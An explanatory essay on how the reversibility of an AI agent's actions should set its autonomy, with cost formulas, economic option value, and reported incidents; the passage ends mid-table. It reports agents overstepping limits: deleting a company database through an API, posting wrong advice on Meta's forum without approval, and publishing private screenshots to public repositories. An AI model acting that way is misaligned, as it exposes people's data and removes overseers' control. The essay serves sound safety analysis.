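# Irreversible harm from AI errors in public-facing systems, and how reversibility should set the level of autonomy

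## What makes a harm irreversible, and what it means to give an AI system authority

Many organisations now let AI act for them in public-facing systems. These are services that people outside the organisation use or depend on, such as shops, support chats, booking sites and government portals, together with the data and infrastructure behind them. The AI is often an agent, which not only produces text but also acts through software tools, for example by changing records, sending messages or running commands. Agents make mistakes, and the harm a mistake does depends heavily on whether anyone can undo it.

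Suppose an online shop's AI support agent writes an email about delayed parcels that mistakenly offers a 50 per cent voucher instead of 5 per cent and includes one customer's home address. If the agent saves the email as a draft, an employee finds it the next morning and deletes it before any customer sees it. If the agent sends it, all 40,000 customers receive the voucher and the address. The model and the text are the same in both cases. After the email is sent, the shop can still limit the damage from the voucher by capping the number it honours, or by apologising and offering less, and it can estimate the cost of either option. It can do very little about the address, because 40,000 people have already received it.

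### Restorable, compensable, irreversible

An action is restorable when someone already entitled to do so can restore the prior state exactly, before any outsider has seen or relied on the change. Saving the bad draft was restorable. An action is compensable when nobody can undo it exactly but the organisation can make up for it at a known and bounded cost, for example with a refund or a correction. The voucher is probably compensable. An action or harm is irreversible when nobody can restore the earlier state or make up for the damage at an acceptable cost. The address belongs in this category.

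Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, trace the idea of compensation to the saga pattern, a 1987 database technique that splits a long transaction into steps and pairs each step with another that offsets it. One of their examples is a booked ticket, which the traveller can cancel for a fee. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a paper on agents that work through graphical interfaces, uses the same three classes under slightly different names. It classes clearing a draft text field as reversible and deleting an account's archives as irreversible.

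Researchers disagree, though, about whether sending an email is irreversible. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper from Google DeepMind, list sending an external email among irreversible tasks and contrast it with drafting one. Considering what the email contained seems to resolve much of the disagreement, since a correction deals tolerably well with a wrong voucher but cannot undo the disclosure of an address. When one action has several effects, it is sensible to classify it by the worst of them, as Waghmare and Sufi (2026) do in *Can You Undo It?*.

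Waghmare and Sufi also spell out what exact restoration requires:

- a full record of the prior state, made before the action or held in an accessible version history;
- a person or system that already has the authority to write that state back, without anyone else's help;
- no outside party that has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Any of these requirements can go unmet even when the others are met. For instance, an audit log may record exactly what a customer's file used to contain while nobody on duty has permission to restore it.

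### Why one command can fall into different classes

How reversible an action is therefore depends at least as much on its circumstances as on the command. The most important circumstances are backups, permissions, elapsed time, and who has seen the result.

A backup is a separate copy of data from an earlier moment. Deleting a product catalogue is a nuisance if there is a good backup, but without one the deletion destroys the only copy. Waghmare and Sufi showed that recovering half-written text in a browser form also depends on what was saved. They closed the tab and tried to get the text back in Chromium, Firefox and Safari. The final text came back in all three browsers when the page had saved every keystroke locally, but when the text sat unsaved in a rich-text editor, the field came back empty in all three, whichever of the two recovery routes they used. They tested only a few made-up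 drafts, so the result doesn't show how often real forms lose text, but it does show that closing a tab can't be assigned a single reversibility class.

Restoring a backup does not undo a disclosure. Even if the shop restored its customer database perfectly within minutes, the recipients of the email would still have the address.

A copy is useful only to someone with permission to restore it. Railway, a cloud hosting company, keeps deleted storage volumes (the virtual disks that hold customers' databases) for 48 hours. According to an automated reply in the support forum thread *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, the way to restore a volume is through a link that Railway emails to workspace administrators. Suppose an employee or an agent can delete a volume but cannot access an administrator's email. If this happens on a Saturday night when the administrators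 are away, nobody at work can restore the volume, even though Railway still has it.

The 48 hours are an undo window, the time after an action during which someone can still cancel or reverse it. Most backups also expire. Railway keeps daily copies for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days, according to its documentation page *Backups*. If an agent corrupts a price table on 1 March and someone notices on 3 March, plenty of clean copies remain. By early April, every daily and weekly copy from before the error has expired, and by June the monthly ones have too. Delay also does damage because colleagues keep working on the same data, and restoring an old copy wholesale erases what they have added.

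Reversibility also depends on who has seen the result. If the shop's agent publishes a wrong price at four in the morning and an employee fixes it three minutes later, before anyone visits the page, the error is restorable. At noon the same error produces orders, which the shop has to honour or cancel. Waghmare and Sufi go further for messages. They class intended delivery to outsiders as irreversible even where the sender can delete the stored message, because the readers may remember it.

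Railway also provides a real case in which the same deletion could be reversible or, as far as the data's owner could tell, permanent, depending on whether a person made it in the web dashboard or a program made it through the API, the interface through which software gives Railway instructions. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* carries Railway's account of how an AI agent deleted the data of PocketOS, a company whose software car rental businesses rely on. A person who clicked "delete" in the dashboard had 48 hours to change their mind, but a program that sent the command volumeDelete through the API deleted the volume at once, "with no way to undo it". In *Postgress volume lost*, another forum thread, a Railway employee told a customer asking about a deletion of 13 April 2026 that the recovery window covered only deletions made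 through the dashboard.

Railway eventually recovered PocketOS's data and has since changed the API to delay all deletions by 48 hours. The original deletion was still not restorable in the sense above, because PocketOS could not have recovered the data alone and had no assurance beforehand that Railway could.

A label on a tool ("delete: dangerous") is therefore a poor guide. Someone has to establish recoverability, meaning how fully, how fast and at what cost the organisation can correct an error with the backups, permissions and people it actually has. Waghmare and Sufi use five classes to sort large numbers of tools, but the three classes are enough to state the problem.

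### Authority is what a system can do, autonomy is what it can do alone

A language model by itself produces only text. It affects the world through tool calls. A tool call is a structured request in which the model names a function, such as "send email", and fills in the details, such as the recipient list and message body. Ordinary software around the model reads the request and runs the function. In the invented shop, the harmless case and the harmful one differ only in whether the agent named "save draft" or "send to all".

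An agent's authority is the set of actions it is permitted and technically able to take. Its autonomy is how far it may use that authority without a person deciding or approving. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), makes the same distinction but uses the term "action-space" for authority. In the framework, an agent's tools and its permissions on them determine its action-space, while its instructions and the level of human involvement determine its autonomy.

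IMDA illustrates the distinction with a software engineering agent in four versions:

| | Less autonomy | More autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller action-space | Sees lists of files, needs approval to read any particular file, cannot write files or use the web | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault, cannot write files or reach external systems |
| Larger action-space | Browses the web and changes files, but only with approval at each step or by a fixed procedure | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and releases the result independently |

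An agent's freedom to act is separate from its power to do things, though people who worry about an agent "acting on its own" tend to treat them as one quantity. The table shows why it helps to ask what tools the agent has. The agent that reads any file it chooses has a good deal of freedom but can break very little. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator. Its autonomy is high because it can run all day in the background without supervision, but it can do hardly anything.

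In its list of risk factors, IMDA counts the reversibility of an agent's actions as a factor in how bad an error would be, and the agent's autonomy as a factor in how likely an error is. It contrasts rescheduling a meeting, which is easy to undo, with emailing outsiders, which is not. It also warns that a change becomes hard to reverse once it triggers downstream obligations, such as a contract or a sale.

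An organisation can restrict an agent's authority or its autonomy. It can reduce the authority of the shop's agent by removing the "send to all" function. It can also keep the function and add an approval gate, a technical stop that holds an action until a person allows it, which reduces the agent's autonomy without changing its authority. The email then waits in a queue until an employee reads and approves it.

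A sentence in the agent's instructions ("ask before you email more than ten people") is not an approval gate, because the email function still works if the agent never asks. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, IMDA recommends that organisations enforce human approval through system-level controls where they can, since an agent may bypass or "forget" instructions in its prompt.

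### Five roles for the person

Feng and colleagues divide the range between a person approving everything and approving nothing into five levels, each named after the role the person plays. They keep the model, tools, environment and request the same at every level, so only the person's role varies. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The right-hand column below applies the levels to the invented shop.

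| Role | What the person does | The email about delayed parcels |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help | An employee writes the email and asks the agent to tidy a paragraph |
| Collaborator | Shares planning and work with the agent, edits its output, can take over at any time | The agent drafts, the employee rewrites the voucher offer and picks the recipients |
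| Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback while the agent plans and acts; can pause it, but may have no way to take over directly | The agent asks how large the voucher should be, then writes and sends |
| Approver | Steps in only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires sign-off | The agent prepares everything and the employee allows or refuses the sending |
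| Observer | Watches the activity log and has an emergency off switch, with no other control | The agent sends, and the employee reads about it in the log |

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision. Designers can have a very capable agent consult a person before every step, or let a weak one run alone on a simple, well-bounded task. Feng and colleagues accept that capability influences autonomy but deny that it determines it. This seems right, and it means that saying a model was so good that nobody thought to check it doesn't fully explain an accident, because somebody chose the model's level of autonomy or let it drift. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions, found that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, was working autonomously for longer. An agent's autonomy can grow in this way without anyone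 changing its permissions.

For public-facing systems, the roles in the table have to belong to someone responsible for the service, usually an employee. This departs from Feng and colleagues, who define the user as whoever issues the initial request. In a support chat that is the customer, who cannot sensibly approve an email to 40,000 other customers and may even be trying to trick the agent. IMDA adapts the levels into four, with no separate consultant, and refers only to "the human".

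Human approval is also a weaker safeguard than it looks. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* leaves open how to keep approvers from rubber-stamping requests and how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval. In the shop, an employee who has approved two hundred harmless emails that day may well approve the one that contains the address.

### Four harms and the claim at issue

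Four kinds of harm matter most when an agent in a public-facing system makes an error. A data leak exposes personal or confidential information to people who still have it after the company closes the leak. Downtime stops customers from using a service, and the business loses revenue that it may never recover. An exploited security flaw, for example in code that an agent wrote, lets in an attacker who may still have access after the company repairs the flaw. Lost public trust means that people stop using or believing a service. Tomašev and colleagues describe trust in automation as fragile and quick to disappear after an unexpected error.

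These harms are the usual reason for arguing that the harder an error is to undo, the less an AI system should do alone. IMDA wants human approval at significant checkpoints, including irreversible actions, and Tomašev and colleagues want tighter control over irreversible tasks than over reversible ones.

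## Why reversibility should set the level of autonomy, and where the argument stops

Controlling irreversible actions more tightly takes money and time, because someone has to check each action before it goes ahead, and customers have to wait. A short calculation shows when the extra control is worthwhile and how much that depends on reversibility.

### When approval is worth its cost

Suppose a wholesaler (an invented one) lets an agent delete duplicate customer accounts, and the agent occasionally deletes an account that was not a duplicate. Whether an employee should approve each deletion beforehand depends on six quantities:

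- p, the probability that an action is an error;
- r, the probability that someone notices the error afterwards and undoes it;
- c, the cost of undoing it;
- L, the loss if nobody undoes it;
- h, the cost of approving one action, including the wait;
- k, the share of errors that the approver catches.

Without approval, an error costs r·c + (1 − r)·L on average. Approval prevents a share k of the errors, so it is worthwhile when

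k · p · [r·c + (1 − r)·L] > h

The left-hand side is the loss that approval prevents per action. The formula assumes that errors the approver misses are as easy to undo later as any others, and that h includes the loss from good actions the approver wrongly refuses.

Say the agent picks the wrong account once in 200 deletions. Restoring an account costs £5 in staff time. If nobody restores it, the wholesaler loses the customer's order history and agreed prices, along with £2,000 of business on average. Checking a deletion takes two minutes, costs £1 and catches 60 per cent of the errors (k = 0.6).

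| Error rate (p) | Chance that someone undoes an error (r) | Approval saves, per action | Worth £1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.99 | £0.07 | No |
| 0.5% | 0.84 | about £1 | Break-even |
| 0.5% | 0 | £6.00 | Yes |
| 0.05% | 0 | £0.60 | No |

The wholesaler should let the agent delete accounts without approval if it has good backups, and pay for approval if it has none. The switch comes near r = 0.84, when the restore procedure works about five times in six. Even at r = 0.99, the 1% of errors that are never undone account for £20 of the £24.95 average cost per error.

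In the last row, nobody can undo anything, but the agent is ten times more reliable, so approval still isn't worth requiring. Reversibility matters a great deal in this calculation, but it does not decide the outcome alone.

### Why reversibility should still come first

Reversibility should set the level of autonomy mainly because a new deployment's error rate is so poorly known. With r = 0.99, the wholesaler can let the agent delete without approval as long as it errs in fewer than about one deletion in 15. With r = 0, the agent must err in fewer than one in 1,200. The wholesaler could confirm the first rate within days, but confirming the second takes far longer, because an agent that errs on average once in 200 deletions still has a better than one-in-three chance of making no mistakes in its first 200.

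When deletions can't be undone, wrongly removing the approval gate also costs more than wrongly keeping it. Suppose the wholesaler knows only that the agent's error rate is either 0.5 or 0.05 per cent. Removing a necessary gate would lose £5 per deletion, while keeping an unnecessary one would waste £0.40. The wholesaler should therefore keep the gate unless it is about 93 per cent sure that the agent has the lower error rate. With r = 0.99, the gate is a waste at either error rate, so the wholesaler doesn't need to know which is correct.

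Errors by one model also tend to resemble each other. If the agent misreads the rule for spotting duplicates, it will misread it in every similar case. If it works through the night, an employee might not notice until nine in the morning, after 400 wrong deletions. The employee can then stop the agent from deleting more accounts. Repairing the damage costs £2,000 if the deleted accounts can be restored, but the loss is £800,000 if they can't.

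Similar errors also weaken checking, particularly when the checker is another AI model. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a proposal for how far AI should write, defend and test software unsupervised, sets this out with a formula from the study of software faults. Let b be the probability that the first system makes an error in a given case, and t the probability that the checker misses it. The share of cases in which an error escapes both is

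E[b]·E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where E means the average over all cases and Cov, the covariance, is positive when both systems struggle with the same cases. Suppose half the cases are easy and neither system fails on them. In the hard half, the agent errs 20 per cent of the time and the checker misses 40 per cent of the errors. Averaged over all cases, the agent errs in 10 per cent and the checker's miss rate is 20 per cent, so if their failures were unrelated, 2 per cent of cases would go wrong unnoticed. The real figure is 4 per cent. A manager who tested this checker with errors planted evenly across all cases would conclude that k was 0.8, when for the agent's own errors it is 0.6.

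It is less certain how strongly real systems' errors coincide. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62 per cent of the programs were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same coding errors. He says nobody has yet measured whether models from one family fail together across writing, defending and testing.

Finally, reversible errors make it cheap to find out what an agent gets wrong. The wholesaler might want to see 20 mistakes before changing the agent's instructions. Those 20 mistakes would cost £100 in total if someone can restore each account, and £40,000 if nobody can.

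### The value of keeping options open

Economists worked out the connection between reversibility and learning in the 1970s. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to preserve a virgin redwood forest or open it to logging when nobody yet knows what preserving it is worth. They argued that planners should reduce the expected benefits of an irreversible decision to account for the options it removes. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

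The averages mislead because they ignore what the planner may learn later. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, sets out a two-period method that can show this for an invented booking site. The site's agent proposes deleting the pages and reviews of some inactive hotels. Deletion saves £300 in moderation costs this season and £300 next season. The hotels have a one-in-five chance of returning next season, in which case the old reviews would be worth £2,000. By then the site will know whether they are returning.

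If the site has to commit now, deleting is worth £600 and keeping everything is worth an average of £400 (a 20% chance of £2,000), so deletion looks better. But the site can also wait, which saves nothing this season. Next season it keeps the reviews if the hotels return and deletes them if they don't, which is worth 0.2 × £2,000 + 0.8 × £300 = £640 on average. Waiting is therefore worth £40 more than deleting now, even though deleting now has a higher average value than committing to keep everything.

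A reversible version of an action can remove the need to wait. Here, the agent could do better still by hiding the pages and keeping the reviews. If that saves the same moderation costs, it is worth £940, because the site gets this season's £300 without giving anything up.

Economists use two names for the gain from waiting, and they don't always mean the same amount. Traeger (2014) separates them in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. The quasi-option value of Arrow, Fisher and Henry is the value of learning, given that one has preserved the asset. For the booking site it is £240, the difference between the value of waiting with the news and the value of keeping everything without it. The option value in Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* is the net value of preserving, here £40, and the site should base its decision on this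 figure. Dixit and Pindyck wrote about companies, and they insist that when a company makes an investment it can't recover, the lost chance to wait for news is part of the investment's cost.

An approval gate buys such an option at price h. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes the general idea as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in. According to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing if nothing can resolve the ignorance. An employee who sees only "Delete account 4471?" knows no more than the agent did, so the wholesaler pays for the delay without learning anything.

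*Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) defines what Henry called the irreversibility effect: a decision-maker who expects to learn more should stay at least as close to the most flexible choice as one who expects to learn less. According to the paper, Arrow, Fisher and Henry established the effect for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that rise in a straight line. Later economists found apparent exceptions where the choice is a matter of degree. Narain and colleagues reply that most of these rest on treating a sufficient condition as a necessary one, and that the rest are probably unimportant in practice. A related paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, accepts that the effect fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later.

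The all-or-nothing result applies to many agent actions, such as deleting an account, which an agent either does or doesn't do. It is less certain to hold for settings such as a daily spending limit, where the organisation chooses an amount.

Estimates of the size of option value vary widely. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than valuing the forests properly. In a small survey about a lake in Iowa, by contrast, the cost of committing early came to more than 75 per cent of what people would pay for cleaner water. The chapter finds too little evidence for a general rule. It seems safest to treat option value as a reason to lean towards the reversible choice in close cases, and to put most of the effort into estimating p and L.

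### What lawyers have done with the idea

Some American appeal courts once applied something close to an automatic rule against irreversible harm. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, recounts that they presumed irreparable damage whenever someone alleged environmental harm, and so favoured halting the project. The Supreme Court rejected that presumption in the 1980s and told judges to balance the harms on each side, though it added that the balance would usually favour protection where environmental injury was likely. Sunstein supports a precautionary principle for irreversible harm, but only with qualifications. Reversibility should have roughly the same status in decisions about agents, as a strong starting point that other facts can outweigh.

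He also cites an argument by Stephen Breyer, then an appeal judge, that officials rarely tear down a nearly finished project, so an environmental assessment that arrives late has little effect even if it is right. Something similar may happen with agents. Once a company has moved its staff to other work because an agent handles deletions alone, restoring the approval gate is expensive, and people will be more resistant to evidence that the agent was never good enough than they would have been at the start.

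### What better planning cannot fix

Could a sufficiently capable agent make reversibility less important by repairing its own mistakes? Zhai and colleagues offer a formal proposition on this point in *Revisable by Design*. They consider an agent that is partway through a task when the user changes the instructions, so that something it has already done no longer fits. The discovery of an error puts the agent in the same position. The cost of putting things right then depends on the class of the earlier action:

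- if the action changed nothing outside the agent, such as reading a file, there is nothing to undo;
- if it was reversible, the agent pays the cost of the opposite action, which is usually small;
- if it was compensable, the agent has to pay for the compensation, and no method of planning avoids this;
- if it was irreversible, the agent cannot fully satisfy the new instructions at all.

The proof is short because each case follows directly from the definitions. An irreversible action is one for which no acceptable compensation exists, so nothing the agent does later can compensate for it. The proposition therefore provides no evidence about how often agents meet such actions or how much harm results, but it does help show where to direct effort. A better model or prompt may make a wrong action less likely, which lowers p, but once the action has happened, recovery depends only on the available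 tools and copies.

Zhai and colleagues also infer that an agent will meet more unavoidable costs on tasks where fewer of its tools are reversible. That does not follow from the definitions alone, because they are based on the number of tools available, not on how often the agent uses each one. An agent with one delete function among ten tools may never call it, or may use it for almost every call.

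In their main experiment, agents that had the changed instructions from the beginning scored 3.79 out of 5 for quality. Agents that received them midway, undid what they could and started again scored 3.17. The tools were simulated and another language model gave the scores, so the gap only roughly indicates how much acting too early lowers quality.

### Objections to the rule

Sunstein grants the objection that, strictly speaking, everything is irreversible because time runs one way. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back, and the same holds for the wholesaler's customer, whose account was missing for a morning before an employee restored it. He answers that whether an act counts as irreversible depends on how narrowly one describes it, and that the practical question is what it would cost to restore the earlier state. That cost varies continuously. The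 classes restorable, compensable and irreversible divide the range for convenience, and the formula does not need a sharp line between them, since the missing morning is included in c. The objection does have force for downtime, since the lost orders do not return when the service is restored.

A more serious objection is that severity matters more than reversibility. Sunstein notes that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, but nobody takes special precautions against it. At first glance, he says, irreversibility matters only because it amplifies harm. The formula supports this. With the wholesaler's error rate and approver, approval is worth £1 only if an average error costs more than about £333. That justifies approval for an error that someone always undoes at a cost of £1,000, but not for a permanent loss of £50.

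So the level of autonomy has to depend on severity too, and careful advocates of reversibility agree. Waghmare and Sufi say explicitly that their classes do not replace judgments about severity, authorisation or field-specific limits. Ghanem calls reversibility the single most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost", but he also uses four others: how severe the consequences are, how quickly someone must decide, whether there is a check independent of the acting model, and whether an attacker can influence what the agent sees. Under his rule, a person must approve generated code that touches login or encryption, even though developers can revert a code change.

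Reversibility has the advantage that an organisation can improve it. The wholesaler can test whether its backups restore an account, and fix them if they don't. It has much less influence over how much a lost account matters to a customer. Severity is also hard to price. Sunstein's second conception of irreversibility concerns losses that differ in kind from money, such as the extinction of a species. He accepts that people make trade-offs involving such losses all the time, and does not claim that what is lost is infinitely valuable. A disclosed home address seems to me a loss of this kind for some people, particularly anyone hiding from a violent former partner. Putting £2,000 in the formula for it may be unavoidable, but the figure is not compensation for the loss.

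An agent's estimated error rate is hard to rely on when setting its autonomy. Many engineers would still rather use reliability than reversibility and let an agent act if it hardly ever errs, and the last row of the table allows for this in principle. But an error rate depends on the inputs as well as the model, and in a public-facing system some inputs come from people trying to trick the model. The rate can also change when the supplier updates the model. An agent that erred once in 2,000 deletions last month may do worse this month even if nobody at the wholesaler has changed anything. Recoverability can deteriorate too, for instance when backups expire or an administrator leaves, but the organisation can check it directly by restoring something.

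Autonomy does not always need high reliability to succeed, either. Ghanem cites the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA that prohibited human help. The finalists' systems found 54 of 63 planted security flaws and produced accepted patches for 68 per cent of those they found. Failing to find or repair a planted flaw in a contest harms nobody, but the same failure rate would be alarming in an agent that deletes customer accounts.

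The rule can also backfire, because waiting may itself cause irreversible harm. In many cases, Sunstein writes, we are dealing with "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". In one of his examples, an order against using a logging road through a forest would ordinarily protect the environment, but if the road is needed to remove diseased trees, the order lets the infection spread. Similarly, if an intruder is copying a public-facing system's customer database, more records are disclosed every minute the system waits for approval. Suppose the leak costs £50 a minute and an approver takes ten minutes to respond. The cost of approval, h, is then £501 instead of £1, far above the £6 that approval saves in the wholesaler's worst case.

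Ghanem proposes that an accountable person define in advance a set of actions the agent may take immediately, all of which the organisation must be able to reverse within a time it can tolerate. For example, the agent may block a suspicious connection if the block expires automatically. Any action outside the set needs approval, and if it can't wait for approval, the agent isn't allowed to take it. This works well in emergencies where a reversible action stops the irreversible harm. It works less well where the only effective response is itself irreversible, because the organisation then has to decide beforehand which permanent loss it would rather risk.

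Caution has two smaller drawbacks that are easy to overlook. Sunstein warns that the burden of keeping options open may fall on the people least able to bear it. A customer who waits three days for someone to approve a £40 refund bears most of the burden of that approval, and a company that counts only its employees' time will set h too low. He also notes that flexibility is sometimes undesirable, because people may want a commitment to be binding. A customer who asks a company to erase her data wants the erasure to be final, and a hidden copy kept in case of error would defeat her request.

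Many reversible errors can add up to a permanent loss, and this is the objection that changes the rule most. Suppose the wholesaler's agent wrongly suspends 30 accounts a day, and an employee restores each within the hour at a cost of £5. A customer whose account disappears for the fourth time may still take her business elsewhere, and restoring the account won't bring her back. Errors can also accumulate faster than staff can repair them. If the agent deletes 400 accounts in a night and the employee can restore 50 a day, restoring them all takes eight days, and the backups may expire before then. In the formula, c rises and r falls as errors accumulate, so values measured on a single error are too optimistic.

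*The Controllability Trap* (2026), a paper on military AI agents, proposes a budget for a similar problem. Each action gets a score from 0, fully reversible, to 1, fully irreversible. The software adds up the scores, and when the total reaches a set limit, the agent has to stop until a person authorises it again. This stops a series of slightly irreversible actions, but it would not stop the account suspensions if each one scored 0, because the total would stay at 0. For a public-facing system, the budget therefore needs to also count the agent's actions and the people they reach, with a limit low enough that the employees on duty can undo everything before the undo window closes.

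## Estimating harm from data leaks

Backups cannot undo a disclosure, so r in the wholesaler's formula (the chance that someone undoes an error) is close to zero for most leaks. The exception is a leak that someone closes before any outsider opens the file, which an organisation can claim only if its logs record who opened what. For other leaks, the estimate depends on L, the loss if nobody undoes the error.

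Attackers cause many leaks by exploiting security flaws, but an AI system can also leak data without an attacker. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, a company that sells data security software, counts 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. That count covers damage in general and isn't a rate, so it doesn't help much in predicting how often a particular agent will leak data.

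### How a system leaks data by mistake

Suppose a customer asks an AI support agent about an order. The agent calls a lookup function, which runs under a shared account that can read every customer's record. The agent enters the wrong order number, or the software around it matches the conversation to the wrong customer. The function returns another customer's record, and the agent copies it into the reply. This triggers no alert, because the shared account had permission to read that record.

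Akamai's *What is ChatGPT Data Leak?* describes an ordinary software bug that, in March 2023, showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats and exposed email addresses and the last four digits of payment cards. A model can also disclose personal data without such a bug. According to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number*, Gemini and ChatGPT gave a Spanish engineer's private number to people looking for pharmacies and other businesses, and at least eight of them contacted him over three months.

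An agent can also send accurate information to the wrong people. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great—until they share your bank statement* reports that Shane Mac, a startup chief executive, gave one Grok Bot agent read-only access to his bank accounts and connected another to his company's Slack chat. His account balances then appeared in a team channel. Mac said the agent had confused chat groups with similar names, and that the Grok Bot team told him it had fixed the problem. Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack* adds that the two agents could communicate with each other, and that other executives could see the figures for about two hours.

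Mac's case shows why read-only access is less safe than it sounds. Zhai and colleagues treat reading a file as an action with nothing to undo, which is true only until the agent passes on what it read. An agent that can read in one place and write in another can disclose anything it reads. In Mac's case, separate agents did the reading and the writing.

### The Meta incident of March 2026

An AI system can cause a leak just by giving advice. In March 2026 a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. According to The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, which drew on internal messages and an incident report, the agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.

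Some of the advice was wrong. A second employee followed it, which gave engineers access to sensitive company and user data they were not authorised to see. The exposure lasted nearly two hours according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, and over two hours according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level.

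Meta confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled". In a longer statement carried by NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data*, Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton said that the agent had only answered a question, that the employee talking to it knew it was a bot, and that the engineer who acted on the answer could have avoided the problem by knowing better or making other checks. The Decoder reports that Meta found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access or made the data public. A source cited by the news aggregator Particle.news in *Meta Confirms ‘Sev 1’ Incident* said that this may have been luck. The same article mentions that Meta's internal report listed other contributing issues.

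The model gave wrong advice, the product design let the agent post without approval, and an employee acted on the post without checking it. All three seem to have been at fault. Clayton's statement blames the employee. But if one employee could expose that much data by following bad instructions, bad advice from a colleague could have caused the same leak, so Meta's access controls are probably partly to blame too.

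The incident also shows why the harm from a leak is hard to estimate. The agent needed only permission to post text for the leak to happen, so someone who had listed its tools beforehand would have estimated the possible leak at close to zero. For an agent that advises staff, the estimate has to include any data the staff could expose by following its advice.

### Why exposure inside a company is easier to bound

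Knowles (2026) reports in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* that Meta said the data had not left the company. An internal leak is easier to contain because the company knows who its employees are. If its systems log every time someone opens a record, it can list who saw what, ask them to delete any copies, and discipline anyone who refuses. It can also cut off everyone's access at once, and search engines don't copy its internal pages. None of this erases what employees remember, and without logs, "no evidence of misuse" may only mean that the company had no records to check.

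The harm from an equivalent public leak is much harder to bound. 302.ai, a service that gives its customers access to many AI models, left 17.6 million files in storage that anyone could open. They included more than 144,000 chat logs, some from another company's customer support chatbot. A person probably misconfigured the storage, and no model was involved. The researchers who found the files report in Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* that they have no evidence that anyone malicious downloaded them, and that they had received no comment from 302.ai. TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* adds that the researchers found the storage in early August 2026 and saw it closed a month later, but that nobody outside the company knows how long it had been open before they found it.

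### Two leaks to the public

In July 2026, users found other people's conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, through Google. Claude's share button saves a snapshot of a conversation at a web address that the user can send to others. Chats are private by default and only shared ones appeared, but chatbot companies had left such links open to search engines, often without users knowing (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic replied that the problem affected only conversations that users had explicitly chosen to share, according to Malwarebytes' *Shared Claude chats were searchable on Google*.

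The main error here was in the product design, because most of the users who pressed the button probably thought they were sending a link to a friend. The model made no error. OpenAI came close to admitting a design error in a similar ChatGPT feature, which it said "introduced too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things they didn't intend to" (Fortune, 2025).

Tech2 noted that Anthropic had removed the chats from search results without disabling the links, so anyone who already had a link could still open the chat. Copies can also survive elsewhere. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* describes how a researcher found shared chats on the Internet Archive, which stores old versions of web pages.

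In September 2026 the security company Glow described a leak in which AI agents themselves decided to publish screenshots. Developers had asked coding agents to change how a screen looked and to show reviewers pictures of the result. The code was in private repositories (project folders) on GitHub, a site where developers store and review code. People can attach images to a review through GitHub's website, but the command-line tool that agents use had no way to do this. Some agents therefore created a public repository and put the screenshots there.

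Glow's *PixelLeak* counts more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations. Images from one manufacturer showed a utility company's billing records and were still online when Glow got in touch. Most companies would have struggled to notice the leaks, because in 93 per cent of cases the images were in repositories that employees had created under their own usernames, outside the company's GitHub organisation. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the upload method as a reusable skill within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings.

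Glow sells security software, so it benefits from alarming findings. According to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026), Glow has not said how it counted the images or whether outsiders downloaded any. But it reproduced the behaviour in its own lab with Claude Code running the Opus 5 model. The model erred by treating a public page as an acceptable place for private images. The missing function, which GitHub added on 1 September, made that error more likely. The companies also let agents use developers' personal accounts without anyone watching.

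Companies sometimes dispute who was at fault for a leak. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) describes one such dispute. The security firm RedAccess reported that apps built with AI tools were exposing data, and Base44, which makes one of the tools, answered that the owners of two of the apps had deliberately made them public. People whose data is exposed suffer the same loss whoever is at fault, but the cause matters for prevention, because a better model won't fix a misleading share button.

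### What people can replace after a leak

How bad a leak is depends largely on whether the people affected can make the leaked information useless.

| Data | What they can replace | What they cannot | Action that limits harm |
|---|---|---|---|
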